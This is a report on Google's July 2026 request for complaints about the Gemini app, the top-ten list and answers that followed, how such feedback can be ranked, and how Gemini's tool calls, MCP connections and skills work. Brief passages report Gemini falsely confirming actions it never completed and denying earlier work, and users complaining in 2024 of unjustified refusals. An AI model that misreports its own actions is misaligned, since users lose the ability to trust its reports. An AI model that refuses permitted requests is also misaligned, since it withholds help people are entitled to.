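# Google's July 2026 request for complaints about the Gemini app, and what it did about them

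## What Google asked in July 2026 and what it answered

The Gemini app is Google's AI assistant for consumers. People use it on the web, on phones and on Mac computers to ask questions, write, make pictures and handle tasks in other software such as Gmail and Google Calendar. It runs on AI models that are also called Gemini, but the app has its own menus, settings and faults. On 8 July 2026 Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the app, asked its users on the social network X what it still did badly. The next day he published the ten leading requests with Google's answer to each, which this report calls the July list.

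Google was asking a very large audience. The app had more than 900 million monthly users by May 2026, up from 400 million a year earlier, according to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), published for I/O, the company's annual developer conference.

Woodward had run the app for a little over a year. *Google Gemini is shaking up its AI leadership ranks* (Albergotti, 2025) reported from internal memos that he was replacing Sissie Hsiao, who had led the project since it was a chatbot named Bard. He remained head of Google Labs, which builds the company's experimental products. The group's main success had been NotebookLM, a research tool that can turn a user's documents into something like a podcast (Google renamed it Gemini Notebook on 16 July 2026). Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, announced Woodward's appointment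 to staff. In August 2026, a month after the July list, Hassabis gave up that post to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. At the time of that move, Google was facing delayed models, departing researchers and pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

Albergotti read Woodward's promotion as a sign that the products built around AI models now mattered as much as the models. Most of what users asked for in July 2026 fits that reading, because they wanted changes to the app itself, such as folders, exports, an edit button and proper scrolling.

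### The redesign and the agent of May 2026

On 19 May, seven weeks before the question, Google gave the app a new interface called Neural Expressive. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Neural Expressive’ redesign, 3.5 Flash, 24/7 Spark agent* (2026) describes the changes. The prompt field became a floating, pill-shaped box. On phones, a single "plus" menu now held both attachments, such as photos and files, and tools, such as image creation. Gemini Live, the mode for spoken conversation, now ran inside the chat instead of taking over the whole screen. Answers that had once been plain text could now include pictures, timelines, narrated videos and interactive graphics.

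Google presented some of this as a response to users. Jenny Blackburn, who leads the design of Gemini's interface, said in Fast Company Middle East's *Google redesigns Gemini AI* that people had asked for an easier way to move between typing, speaking and using the camera.

Reviewers liked the look and Gemini Live but were more critical of the rest. Android Authority's *I tried Gemini's redesigned Android app. Here's what Google got wrong* (2026) compared the old and new versions on different phones and judged the new one the best-looking Gemini app so far, yet the reviewer kept wanting to go back to the old one. The clutter had moved into the plus menu, where a new user would expect to find only attachments. The richer answers also appeared only when the reviewer asked for visuals. A month after the launch, Android Authority's *Gemini’s new app design makes me worried for the future of Android*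 complained that the thin type was harder to read and that Google had moved the account switcher from the top right corner to the bottom of the side panel. Switching between a work account and a personal account now took two gestures instead of one swipe, and the panel closed after each switch.

Snyder (2026) was more positive, writing in *I barely use Gemini's default chatbot after trying the new Gemini Live* that Live was finally useful for everyday queries. Google also kept adjusting the design. Li (2026) reported in *Gemini app starts rolling out big side panel simplification, settings redesign* that it was rolling out a simpler side panel by late September.

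Google announced Gemini Spark on the same day as the redesign. Spark is an agent inside the app that carries out multi-step tasks for the user. Google's examples include checking monthly credit card statements for hidden subscription fees, and combining meeting notes from emails and chats into a finished document with a covering email. Spark runs on Google's servers, so it keeps working after the user closes their laptop. Google designed it to ask before it spends money or sends an email. It works closely with Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Docs.

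Few people could use Spark at first, because Google announced it as a beta for American subscribers to Google AI Ultra, a plan that starts at $99.99 a month. When Spark came to the Mac app on 30 June, Google still restricted it to Ultra subscribers but included more countries (Google, *Release Notes*, 2026). The restriction matters for the July list because Woodward cites progress in Spark in two of his answers.

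### Earlier rounds of public feedback

Google had publicly taken complaints about Gemini before. In February 2024 it released a Gemini app for Android that could replace Google Assistant, its older voice assistant, although Gemini could not yet set reminders or start routines (saved sequences of actions). Jack Krawczyk, then the product lead, posted a "day 2 recap" on X that sorted user reactions into what they liked and what needed fixing. In the post, which Android Central's *Google vows to address Gemini's existing issues fast* reproduces, he invited more feedback and said the team was reading all of it.

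9to5Google's *Lack of Assistant features* lists the faults, starting with missing Assistant tasks such as calendar entries and reminders, followed by a voice input panel that made users press a send button, unjustified refusals, no way to run code, and "preachy guardrails". Google fixed the voice panel almost at once. Within about a week, Krawczyk said refusals had fallen by roughly half since launch, according to Android Central's *Google promised to fix Gemini, and some improvements are already here*.

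Gemini's integration with Google's own apps was already a leading complaint in 2024, when its Workspace connection covered only Gmail, Drive and Docs. It was the top complaint more than two years later, in July 2026. Unlike Krawczyk's follow-up, which included a rough number, Woodward's answers contain no numbers.

Before the redesign, Raiza Martin, a former Google employee, had also complained on X about the app's interface, writing that it was the main reason she hadn't switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google AI Studio (a Google service for developers), replied that a revamp was coming, according to Android Authority.

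Before July, the best-documented case of Woodward responding to complaints came at the end of May 2026 and concerned usage limits. Google had just begun to count each prompt against a user's quota according to the computing power it used. The quota refreshed every five hours until the user reached a weekly cap. Many people ran out sooner than they expected. On 29 May Woodward wrote on X that Google had heard the complaints and was rolling out several fixes. One fix capped how much quota a single prompt to Gemini 3.1 Pro could use, according to 9to5Google's *Google adjusts Gemini’s new usage limits in response to complaints* (2026). Woodward also clarified that prompts to Flash-Lite, a lighter model, should be free (Thurrott, 2026).

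In that case Google responded to unprompted complaints from users, whereas the July post openly invited them. 9to5Google's *Google asks for Gemini app feedback & details top 10 requests* says this was not Woodward's first such invitation but doesn't identify an earlier one.

Users can also complain through the app's ordinary feedback channel, by rating an answer or reporting a problem. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* explains that Google then receives the conversation along with the comment, including any files and any personal content that Gemini drew from connected apps. A reply on X is public, so other users can see it and agree, but it doesn't include any of this data. An engineer who reads "Gemini can't find my emails" there has no record of what went wrong.

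### The posts of 8 and 9 July

On 8 July, Woodward asked what people were surprised that Gemini still could not do well, and what Google "should have fixed a long time ago", as quoted in Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026). More than 1,400 replies arrived within 12 hours, and the total had passed 1,700 by the time the press wrote about the results on 9 July. Woodward's ranking was an early count, taken about a day after the question, and he introduced it as the top ten "from your feedback so far".

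Some of the requests use technical terms. A tool call is a structured request that a model sends to other software to carry out an action. To schedule a meeting for Tuesday at ten, for example, the model has to choose the calendar tool and send it the right date and time in the right format, and the calendar creates the event. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. A skill is a saved set of instructions that the assistant loads when a task needs it. Notebooks are spaces in the app that group chats, files and instructions on one subject. Deep Research is a mode that searches many sources and writes a long report, and Nano Banana is Google's name for its image models in Gemini.

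| Rank | What users asked for | What Google answered on 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google Workspace connections that work more reliably | "On it"; Spark has improved, but the whole app needs to be "much better" |
| 2 | More reliable tool calls | Strong agreement; "noticeable gains soon" |
| 3 | Projects and folders for chats | Notebooks are "not enough"; Google will rethink the design and report back |
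| 4 | MCP connections and custom skills | Early support exists in Spark; Google is working on wider access and more connections |
| 5 | Deep Research: export to NotebookLM, and switching between Deep Research and other models in one chat | Good ideas; Google will "figure something out" |
| 6 | No watermarks on Nano Banana images | Google will discuss possible adjustments; AI rules vary by country |
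| 7 | Editing of any message in a chat | "On it"; Google aims to add this and keep its chat branching feature |
| 8 | More accurate voice dictation | A priority area; Woodward's team will study the replies |
| 9 | A fix for scrolling bugs in the mobile app | "Doing this" |
| 10 | A fix for the "celebrity likeness" guardrails, which limit pictures of famous people | Google plans to keep them as they are "right now" |

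None of the answers in the table includes a delivery date. The only set time was for a conversation about the watermarks, which Woodward wrote that Google would have later that day.

Some commitments were much firmer than others. The plainest was "Doing this", about the scrolling bugs. Woodward was nearly as direct about message editing, although he said only "we'll aim to". He accepted the complaints about folders and Deep Research without saying what Google would build, and admitted that he hadn't known about the Deep Research problems. Android Authority thought that admission was candid and probably the purpose of asking for complaints. It is also a little surprising, since one of the two problems was that users couldn't export from Deep Research to NotebookLM, the research tool that Woodward's own group had launched.

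On dictation, he offered to investigate further and said he might send some users direct messages for more detail. This complaint also followed a recent change. In May, Google had announced that it had re-engineered the app's microphone so that people could talk through an idea without being cut off. That change dealt with interruptions, while users in July wanted the app to transcribe their words correctly.

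Woodward could point to work already done on Workspace and on MCP and skills, but that work was in Spark. It had not yet helped someone on the free version of the app who could not get Gemini to find an email. Woodward acknowledged this when he wrote that the improvement had to reach the entire app.

### What the press made of it

Some coverage made the exchange sound bigger than it was. The News International's *Google admits biggest Gemini app problems, promises major fixes* (2026) opens with the claim that Woodward asked users to list "everything wrong" with the product, though its next paragraph gives the narrower question correctly. The headline fits only some of the answers, which included "Doing this", several promises to think about a problem, and one refusal. The article leaves out the celebrity guardrails and the watermarks, so its readers would not learn of the refusal.

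The same article wrongly attributes to Google the claim that tool calls will improve "thanks to future model enhancements". Woodward promised improvements soon but didn't say how they would come about. 9to5Google guessed that they would come from future models, and printed this as its own comment beneath Woodward's answer. The guess is plausible, since choosing the right tool and filling in the request correctly depend largely on the model. If it was right, promising improvements "soon" was risky. Google had said in May that its next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would arrive the following month, and in early August Axios was still describing it as months behind schedule.

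Woodward asked what Google should have fixed long ago, which is narrower than asking for "everything wrong." People were therefore more likely to name old annoyances and missing basics than worries about price, privacy or whether Gemini's answers are true, and none of those worries is among the ten requests. Usage limits are also missing, although anger over them had led Google to change them six weeks earlier. Reviewers had focused on the redesign's plus menu and account switcher in May and June, but no entry asks for the old layout back, and the only one about how the app behaves on screen concerns scrolling. The replies came from people who follow a Google executive's posts closely enough to answer them, and Woodward has not published a count for any of the ten requests, so a complaint's absence from the list is weak evidence that users in general were content.

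## How the list was made and how to check each promise

Woodward introduced the July list as a "stack rank" of users' feedback. A stack rank is a single ordered list without ties, which product teams use to decide what to work on first. The term alone doesn't show how Google arrived at the order. Woodward could have ranked the requests by the number of people who made each one, the likes their replies received, how much trouble each problem causes, or some mixture of these and his own judgement.

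### From replies to a ranking

To turn 1,700 free-form replies into a ten-line list, someone usually removes duplicates, groups the remaining replies by theme, counts each group, and then decides whether anything besides the count should affect the order.

Duplicate complaints should be removed only when the same person posted them, so if five people post the same sentence, all five posts should stay. *On the Automated Processing of User Feedback*, an overview from 2024, explains that even an uninformative report such as "the app keeps crashing" is useful, because the number of such reports indicates how severe the bug is. Whoever counts the complaints also has to decide whether a reply that lists four problems counts once or four times.

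Grouping complaints is harder. For *What Users Think of Generative AI*, Hossain, Jahan and Shammo (2026) collected 54,748 app store reviews of six AI apps, including Gemini. They kept 17,012 after removing reviews that were not in English, had fewer than ten words or repeated an earlier text. Their software converted each review into a set of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped reviews with similar numbers. This produced 63 topics, which they had the software merge into 24. But 26.9% of the reviews fitted none of them.

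To check the result, two people sorted 300 of the reviews by hand into 12 themes. They disagreed on 112, even though they had practised together beforehand. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.544, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the software and the final human labels was only 0.241. The software did well on sign-in problems, which people describe in the same few words, but it missed every review the humans had labelled as about trust or privacy.

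Language models can do this sorting too. Mallya, Ferrari and colleagues (2025), in *From Online User Feedback to Requirements*, tested five small open models on two sets of app reviews that people had already labelled. The models had to separate feature requests, bug reports and everything else in one test, and identify the quality a reviewer was talking about, such as usability or performance, in the other. Their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses cases or labels them wrongly, ranged from about 0.47 to 0.68. In the test on qualities, the average rose from 0.47 to 0.51 when the prompt told the models to reason step by step. *User Reviews as a Source for Usability Requirements* (2026) also found that a model's reliability in spotting usability complaints depended strongly on the prompt. When Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Requirements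 Engineering*, added two much larger models and other kinds of task, no model was best throughout.

Google has far stronger models than the five that Mallya and colleagues ran on a single workstation. A stronger model would make fewer obvious mistakes, but it couldn't settle which theme is right when two trained people disagree about a review, as happened with more than a third of the reviews that Hossain and colleagues checked.

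The way comments are grouped can change how common each complaint appears. *LLM-based Models for Detecting Emerging Topics in Service Feedback* (Tavakoli, Bankey and Bravo, 2026) compared ways of sorting 8,161 comments sent to a tax authority into 13 categories. The authority's officers could give each comment only one category, and they put a large share under "Timeliness". A general language model, which could give a comment several categories, spread the comments much more evenly. It agreed with the officers on 24.27% of comments, while a second model trained on the authority's material agreed on 66.64%. "Timeliness" was always the largest category, but the size of its lead varied with the sorter and the rules.

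The top of a feedback ranking may therefore be more reliable than the rest. *Enhancing User-Feedback Driven Requirements Prioritization* (2026) supports this, finding that user feedback was a more accurate guide to the highest-ranked requests than to lower ones. It also found that grouping related requests before ranking them gave better results than treating each one separately. The first finding is a reason to take first place on the July list more seriously than the difference between, say, seventh and ninth.

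The last step is deciding what else should count. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on it:

| Complaint | Replies | Likes on those replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini can't find an email | 90 | 300 |
| Gemini puts an event on the wrong day | 80 | 200 |
| Gemini can't edit a document | 70 | 150 |
| Chats need folders | 150 | 600 |
| Users can't edit an earlier message | 110 | 1,200 |

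If Google counts the first three complaints as one Workspace problem, that problem comes first, with 240 replies. If it counts them separately, folders come first and the missing email drops to third. If it ranks by likes instead of replies, message editing comes first under either grouping. Ranking by severity could change the order again, since an event on the wrong day can make someone miss a flight, while a missing folder adds a few seconds of searching.

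The first two entries on Google's list overlap. A calendar event on the wrong day is both a failure of the Workspace connection and a failed tool call, so a reply about it could have gone under either heading.

### What Google disclosed about its method

9to5Google quotes Woodward as calling Workspace "the clear #1 request", which suggests that it was noticeably ahead of the second-place request. He gave no figures and didn't explain how Google grouped the replies or whether likes affected the ranking.

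The News International says Woodward reported reading every reply, which 9to5Google and Android Authority don't mention. Reading 1,700 replies at ten seconds each would take less than five hours, so this is possible. The same article calls the ten his "favourites", which would make the list a personal selection, but Woodward's own phrase, a stack rank "from your feedback", implies something closer to a count.

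The list includes two requests that were awkward for Google. It declined to change the celebrity guardrails, and it has to deal with regulation on the watermarks. Including these requests is some evidence that Woodward didn't choose the list to flatter Google, though he could still have left out other complaints.

### Why 1,700 replies are not a poll

With 1,700 replies, it is tempting to read the list as a survey of Gemini's users. Suppose that Google had instead picked 1,700 users at random, and that 340 of them, or 20%, complained about Workspace. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, would be

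1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,700) ≈ 0.019,

or about 2 percentage points. The share among all users would then probably lie between 18% and 22%. This would hold however many people use the app, because the precision of a random sample depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population.

The formula only works if the sample is chosen at random. The people who answered Woodward's post were a self-selected sample, because they had to use X, come across the post and care enough to reply.

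For example, suppose 100,000 Gemini users saw the post and 10,000 of them (10%) had trouble with Workspace. If 3.4% of those 10,000 replied to complain about it, and about 1.5% of the other 90,000 replied about something else, there would be 340 replies about Workspace and roughly 1,360 about other things. Workspace would then account for 20% of the replies, although only 10% of the people who saw the post had the problem. With ten times as many replies at the same rates, the calculated margin of error would shrink to 0.6 points, but the result would still be 10 points too high.

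To correct for this, Google would need to know how likely people with each complaint were to reply, which a thread on X can't show. People could also read earlier replies before writing their own. Some may have repeated a complaint that was already popular, while others may have just liked the earlier reply. The replies show that people who follow Google closely have these complaints, but not how common each one is.

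### Complaints in other places

People complained about different things elsewhere that summer. *The 2026 Stability Crisis* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, opened soon after the I/O conference in May. Its first post described Gemini getting stuck on "Thinking…", Google switching users to a weaker model without telling them, and finished answers vanishing before anyone could read them. The poster asked Google to put stability ahead of new features.

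One commenter asked for a fairly simple Google Sheets file and after five minutes got a sheet with one line of text in the first cell. They also wrote that Gemini sometimes acted as if it had done a task when it hadn't. Another was building software over a long chat when Gemini began repeating itself and denying that it had produced earlier work. It recovered after the user solved the problem in a new chat and pasted the result into the old one. Several people wrote that Gemini guessed or made things up. The thread's title was bound to attract people who agreed with it. The technical explanations in the thread, such as hidden filters that erase answers, come from users, not Google.

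Lost context also came up in reviews on Apple's App Store. On the Romanian page in mid-June, one subscriber wrote that Gemini couldn't read information sent two messages earlier and that whole conversations had disappeared. Another, who used Gemini to study, complained that it forgot the subject partway through a conversation. A third reviewer had trouble with image quality and updating documents on a phone. Google replied publicly to that review, but only to ask for a report through the app's feedback form.

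Gemini also had an outage on 10 June, four weeks before Woodward's question. Simons (2026) reported in *Gemini not working for you?* that it began shortly after 6 a.m. Eastern time and that users were getting error codes 1099 and 1076. Some of his colleagues had no trouble, while others had problems with certain models or with asking one question straight after another. Google's status pages didn't show the outage at first. Nearly six hours after it began, Google had acknowledged the errors but was still looking for the cause.

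Research from the months before July gives a similar picture, though the numbers are small. Hossain and colleagues analysed 812 Gemini reviews from Google Play in May 2026, and their software classed 38.7% as negative. Server errors were the largest of the six kinds of friction they scored for Gemini, ahead of pricing, but negative reviews about servers made up only 1.72% of the Gemini sample, or about 14 reviews. The 38.7% is probably too high for reviewers as a whole, because the researchers dropped very short reviews, which tend to be praise. People with strong opinions are also more likely to write app store reviews.

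Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 users of AI chat tools in late 2025, mostly through Reddit and professional networks. Of 170 answers about the tools' most frustrating limitation, 22.4% concerned hallucination (a model stating invented facts as true) and 10.0% concerned lost context. Hallucination complaints were most often about ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers' sample was also self-selected, and they advise readers to treat the counts as rough signs of what was on people's minds.

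### Why invented facts, lost context and outages are missing

None of these three problems has its own entry among the ten, probably in large part because the wording of Woodward's question led people to think of missing features.

This effect can be strong. In a survey, Awan and colleagues asked people about their frustrations and which feature they most wanted their preferred model to have or do better. Hallucination was the most common frustration, at 22.4%, but only 8.8% asked for better factual accuracy, fewer than asked for image and video generation (15.7%) or long-term memory (11.9%).

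Users reported the June outage on X the day it happened. *Unveiling Inclusiveness-Related User Feedback in Mobile Applications*, a 2023 comparison of Reddit, X and the Play Store, noted that people often use X to contact support or to report technical problems as they happen. By 8 July the outage was over, and few people would have thought of it as something Gemini "still" couldn't do.

Some of the missing complaints may be included in other entries. When Gemini's reply confirms a calendar event that it never created, the information is invented, but whoever sorts the replies would probably file the complaint under tool calls. Someone who asks for projects may partly want Gemini to retain the background to their work. Vague complaints, such as "It just keeps guessing", are also harder to group than specific ones, such as "let me edit my messages".

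Google may also have left such complaints out. The replies are public, so anyone could recount them, although a recount would cover only the people who chose to reply. Either way, Google could deliver everything on the July list without addressing the forum's main complaints.

### What asking in public is good for

Woodward learned of the two Deep Research problems from replies on X, and apparently had not heard of them through Google's own channels. Self-selection does little harm when the aim is to find problems like these, because one clear reply is enough to reveal a problem, even if the person who wrote it isn't a typical user.

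Other software companies also overlook problems that their users notice. According to *On the Automated Processing of User Feedback*, about 20% of the defects that people report in app reviews may be missing from developers' own lists of known bugs. Asking in public is also cheap and quick, and it let Woodward ask people for more details, as he offered to do about dictation. His public replies also gave users commitments they could hold Google to.

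The replies are a weak basis for setting priorities unless Google checks them against other evidence. The software firms in *Unveiling the Life Cycle of User Feedback*, a 2023 interview study, drew on social media, app reviews, support requests and usage records, and checked these sources against each other before deciding what to build. Google has all of these sources for Gemini and may well have compared them with the replies, but Woodward published only the list.

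He could also have asked a second question. In *Dynamic Surveys* (2026), a language model groups people's open answers while the survey is still running. Respondents rate how closely each group matches their own experience, then rank the groups by their value to everyone. If Google had asked a random sample of users to rate and rank its ten themes this way, it would have had meaningful counts and learned whether people who never post on X agree.

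### Sorting the ten answers

This report classifies Google's answers by how much Google promised, so that readers can judge whether it kept its word. An answer is a firm commitment if Google accepted the request and either said work was under way or told users to expect a result. It is an intention if Google accepted the complaint but didn't commit to a particular outcome. Google gave no dates for either kind.

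| Kind of answer | Requests | What would keep the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Firm commitment | Workspace connections; tool calls | Fewer failures, in the whole app |
| Firm commitment | MCP connections and custom skills | Access beyond the early users of Spark, and more connections |
| Firm commitment | Message editing | Users can edit any message and still branch a chat |
| Firm commitment | Scrolling bugs | The mobile app scrolls properly |
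| Intention without a date | Folders for chats | A new design, and the report that Woodward promised |
| Intention without a date | Deep Research | Some solution to both problems |
| Intention without a date | Voice dictation | Fewer transcription errors |
| Matter to be discussed | Watermarks on Nano Banana images | A decision that Google explains |
| Refusal | Celebrity guardrails | Nothing; Google promised no change |

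Two of these classifications are debatable. Message editing could count as an intention, because Woodward followed "On it" with "We'll aim to do this". Tool calls are among the firm commitments because he told users to expect "noticeable gains soon", although he didn't define "noticeable". Even a firm promise can be harder to check than whether an edit button exists. For example, users can't tell just by looking whether Gemini finds the right email more often than it did in July.

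### Ranking the evidence of delivery

Evidence that Google has delivered something comes in five grades, from weakest to strongest:

1. An app teardown, in which someone inspects the app's code and finds an unfinished feature. Google may change the feature or never release it.
2. An announcement that a feature is coming. This commits Google in public, but users can't yet use anything.
3. A staged rollout, in which some users, plans or countries have the feature and others are waiting.
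4. General availability, when everyone the promise covered can use the feature.
5. A measured improvement, when the same test, run before and after, shows that the feature works better.

On 17 November, Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that Tasks in Gemini, which does jobs on the user's behalf, was now free in six countries, with new features starting in the United States. Because the rollout was staged, a user in another country could read the announcement and still not have the free version.

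At the end of July, Google (2026) announced in its monthly round-up of new features that Spark was available worldwide and that people could now dictate into any active window on a Mac. The dictation update lets people dictate in more places, but it doesn't address the July complaint about accuracy.

Message editing and folders count as delivered once they are generally available, because people wanted the features themselves. General availability isn't enough for Workspace, tool calls or dictation, which already existed in July and drew complaints because they often failed. A Workspace improvement that reaches only Spark would be partial delivery, since Woodward's promise covered the whole app.

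Measuring reliability takes more than trying a feature a few times. Suppose Gemini failed at 20% of calendar tasks in July and fails at 15% now. A tester would need about 900 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A reviewer who tries ten tasks and sees one failure can't tell whether the failure rate is 20% or 15%. A number from Google would help only if Google also explained what it had counted. When Krawczyk said in 2024 that refusals had fallen by roughly half, outsiders had no test they could repeat.

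Google can change the model behind the app without announcing it, so tool calls might get better or worse with no public record. If Google has published no measurement and nobody outside the company has run a suitable test, the fair verdict on a promise of better reliability is "not shown" rather than "broken". Missing features are easier to judge. If users still can't edit an older message in early December, Google has not yet delivered that request.

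## How Gemini works inside Gmail, Docs and other apps, and where it fails

If a user types "Find my flight email, put the flight in my calendar and share the itinerary with Ana" into the Gemini app, Gemini has to make about five tool calls: search Gmail, open the right message, create a calendar event, write the itinerary in a document, and share the document with Ana. The top request on the July list was for Gemini to work better with Google Workspace. The faults people complain about may lie in any of these calls or in Gemini's reply afterwards. Granting the fourth request, for MCP connections and custom skills, would extend the same process to services that Google doesn't run.

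### From the request to the report

The model receives the user's words and a description of each tool it may use, including the tool's name, what it does and the details it needs, which programmers call arguments. The model has to work out from this that it should start by searching Gmail rather than the web.

Gemini can choose the wrong tool, or none at all. The user may then get general advice on finding airline emails, or a reply that Gemini can't see an inbox they have already connected. Strange Loop Canon's *In defense of Gemini*, an essay from the time of the Gemini 2.0 models, complained of "a complete lack of proper tool calling" and reported that Gemini sometimes still didn't know whether it could read attachments. Those models were long out of date by July 2026, so the essay shows only that the complaint is old. Users can guide the choice of tool by naming the app. In Google Classroom,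 for example, Gemini normally works out when information from a class is relevant, but Google tells teachers they can type "@Classroom" to make it look there.

Next the model fills in the arguments. A simplified request to the calendar might look like this:

```
create_event
  title:  Flight to London
  start:  14 August 2026, 18:30, New York time
  end:    15 August 2026, 06:30, London time
```

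If the model puts both times in New York time, the seven-hour flight becomes a twelve-hour event, and the arrival appears as 11:30 London time. The calendar accepts the request because a twelve-hour event is valid. The user sees an event with the right title on the right day and may not notice the mistake until someone turns up at the airport five hours late. The model can also search for too narrow a phrase, copy the date of a cancelled booking, or pick the wrong Ana from the user's contacts.

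*Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Google's help page for the agent, explains that users must first connect Workspace to Gemini. Spark's confirmation requests cover messages, purchases and changes to the user's data, and its edits to a shared document always need the user's approval.

Tasks here typically fail by stopping to wait for the user's input. Someone who hands over the flight request and closes the laptop may come back to find an unanswered question and nothing added to the calendar. On 13 July Google added more detail to the notifications Spark sends when it needs input, according to its dated change log, *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). Other limits are deliberate. In Classroom, Gemini can draft an assignment but can't post it or enter grades. A teacher who asked it to set homework and got only a draft might well report that as a bug.

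If the permissions are in order, the app carries out the request and sends back a reply, such as a list of emails, a link to the new event or an error message. An error is fairly easy to handle, since the model can try again or tell the user. An empty list is harder to interpret, because it could mean that no flight email exists, or that the airline wrote "e-ticket receipt" and Gemini searched for "flight confirmation". In the second case, Gemini tells the user that there is no such email, even though the user can see it in Gmail.

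The model uses each reply to prepare the next call, so an early mistake can spread. If Gemini opened last year's booking, the calendar event and the itinerary will match each other but both be wrong. To undo something Spark has done, the user follows the link in its confirmation and makes the change in the Workspace app. That works for a calendar event, but the last call in this example is the hardest to reverse because Ana may have read the document by then.

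Finally, Gemini reports the result to the user. The model writes this message itself, so "I've added the flight to your calendar" can appear even if the calendar returned an error or the model never sent the request. The user can't tell these two failures apart. A commenter on Google's developer forum had complained about such false confirmations. They may be the most damaging failure, because the user has no reason to check.

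Each Spark task has a panel where people can check the completed, current and planned steps, along with the files Gemini has read or changed. A link that opens a new calendar event is much better evidence that Gemini created it than a message saying so.

### How small failure rates add up

A feature can fail often even when each of its steps rarely fails. If each call succeeds with probability *p*, and the calls are independent, a task of *n* calls succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. With five calls that each succeed 95% of the time, that probability is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, so nearly one request in four fails.

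| Success rate of each call | 1 call | 3 calls | 5 calls | 10 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 98% | 98% | 94% | 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

Raising the success rate of each call from 95% to 98% cuts failed five-call tasks from 23% to 10%, which users would probably notice. But tasks with more calls fail more often, and Google wants people to give longer jobs to an agent such as Spark. An agent with a 98% success rate per call fails more often on ten-call tasks than a simpler assistant with a 95% success rate per call does on three-call tasks.

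Real failures are not independent. During an outage, all five calls in a task fail together, so the failures fall on fewer tasks. If each call succeeds 95% of the time, the share of five-call tasks that succeed must be between 75%, if no task has more than one failure, and 95%, if all five calls always fail together.

Retrying helps only when Gemini detects the failure. If half of the failed calls return an error and Gemini retries each of those once, with the same 95% chance of success, each call succeeds about 97.4% of the time and the whole task about 88%. If every failure returned an error, the task would succeed almost 99% of the time. For failures that return no error, such as using the wrong time zone or last year's booking, a confirmation screen that shows the details before Gemini creates the event may help more than another attempt.

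Google hasn't published success rates for individual calls, so the percentages here are illustrative. They explain how users could find the assistant unreliable even when Google's engineers see a tool that nearly always works.

### How MCP connects an outside service

Google can build its own links between Gemini and Gmail, but someone has to write a connection for other companies' software. If ten AI assistants each needed a separate connection to each of 50 services, developers would have to write 500. MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives both sides a common format, so each assistant and each service needs to support it only once.

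The service's owner runs an MCP server, a program with a web address that offers a set of tools. When Gemini connects, the server sends a list of the tools with their descriptions and arguments. The process then works as in the flight example, except that Gemini sends the call to the outside server, which does the work and returns the result.

MarginEdge, which makes restaurant management software, shows its customers how to set this up. They open Gemini's connected apps page, find the section "Custom apps for Spark", paste in MarginEdge's server address and confirm it. The company estimates that this takes a minute or two. Many services then ask the user to sign in through OAuth, a standard method in which the user logs in on the service's own page and the service gives Gemini limited access without sharing the password.

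Most people who use Canva or OpenTable with Gemini don't have to do any of this, because Google has already arranged the connection. They only switch it on and link an account. These ready-made connections also use MCP, but Google chooses the partner, while users choose the server for a custom app.

MCP gives a model more tools but doesn't make it better at choosing between them. If someone connects a second calendar, Gemini has to choose which one to put the flight in. Meeting the fourth request on the July list could therefore make the first two harder to meet.

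### How a skill differs from a connection

Our traveller could write a skill that tells Gemini to put the flight number in the event's title, use local time at each airport and always send Ana a link that doesn't allow editing. Gemini would then follow those rules for every trip, and the time zone mistake would be less likely.

The skill can't open Gmail, though, so if the user hasn't connected Workspace, Gemini will have instructions for handling a flight email but no way to find one. An MCP connection gives Gemini access to a service but no information about how the user likes things done.

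Google's Spark help page separates the task (what the user wants), the schedule (when Gemini should do it) and the skill (how to do it). A user can name the skill, or Spark can pick one that seems relevant. Gemini can also combine skills. In Google's example, it uses a travel booking skill and an email writing skill to rebook a room and send the confirmation. When Spark picks the skill, it can pick the wrong one, and a user may not realise that an old skill is still affecting the result.

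### What Spark supported in July, and who had it

By the time Woodward published his answers on 9 July, Spark could search and summarise email, write replies, schedule and cancel events, and create documents. On 29 June, Google had added custom MCP connections to Spark, as well as Google Keep and Google Tasks, its apps for notes and to-do lists. It announced the custom connections in *Gemini Spark updates*, along with ready-made links to Canva for design, Dropbox for files, Instacart for groceries, OpenTable for restaurant bookings and Zillow for rental homes.

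According to Google's release notes, three of the five, OpenTable, Canva and Instacart, began rolling out to Gemini's ordinary chat on 19 May. They were available only in English, and OpenTable and Instacart only in American English. Spark got them on 1 July. Custom connections and skills started in Spark instead, and the ordinary chat did not get them.

On 14 July, Google let Spark edit existing spreadsheets and presentations, change shared documents and add images. These additions were useful for anyone who wanted Gemini to do more in Workspace, but they aren't evidence that it had improved at finding an email, which it could already attempt.

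Access widened quickly on paper, first by country and then by price. The table combines Google's log with later announcements.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access to Spark |
|---|---|
| Late May | Google AI Ultra subscribers in the United States |
| 17 June | Subscribers in more countries, but not in Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Nigeria, South Korea or most of Europe |
| 14 July | Ultra subscribers wherever the Gemini app works, except the European Economic Area (EEA), Nigeria, Switzerland and the UK |
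| 16 July | Google AI Pro subscribers in the United States |
| End of July | Pro subscribers in more than 160 other countries |
| 17 November | Adults in the United States, Australia, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea, free of charge |

Spark's expansion from Ultra to Pro mattered mainly because it lowered the price of access. Engadget's *Google is expanding access to its Gemini Spark agentic AI assistant* put Pro at $20 a month and Ultra at $100 to $200. When Woodward cited Spark's progress on 9 July, even Pro subscribers couldn't use it.

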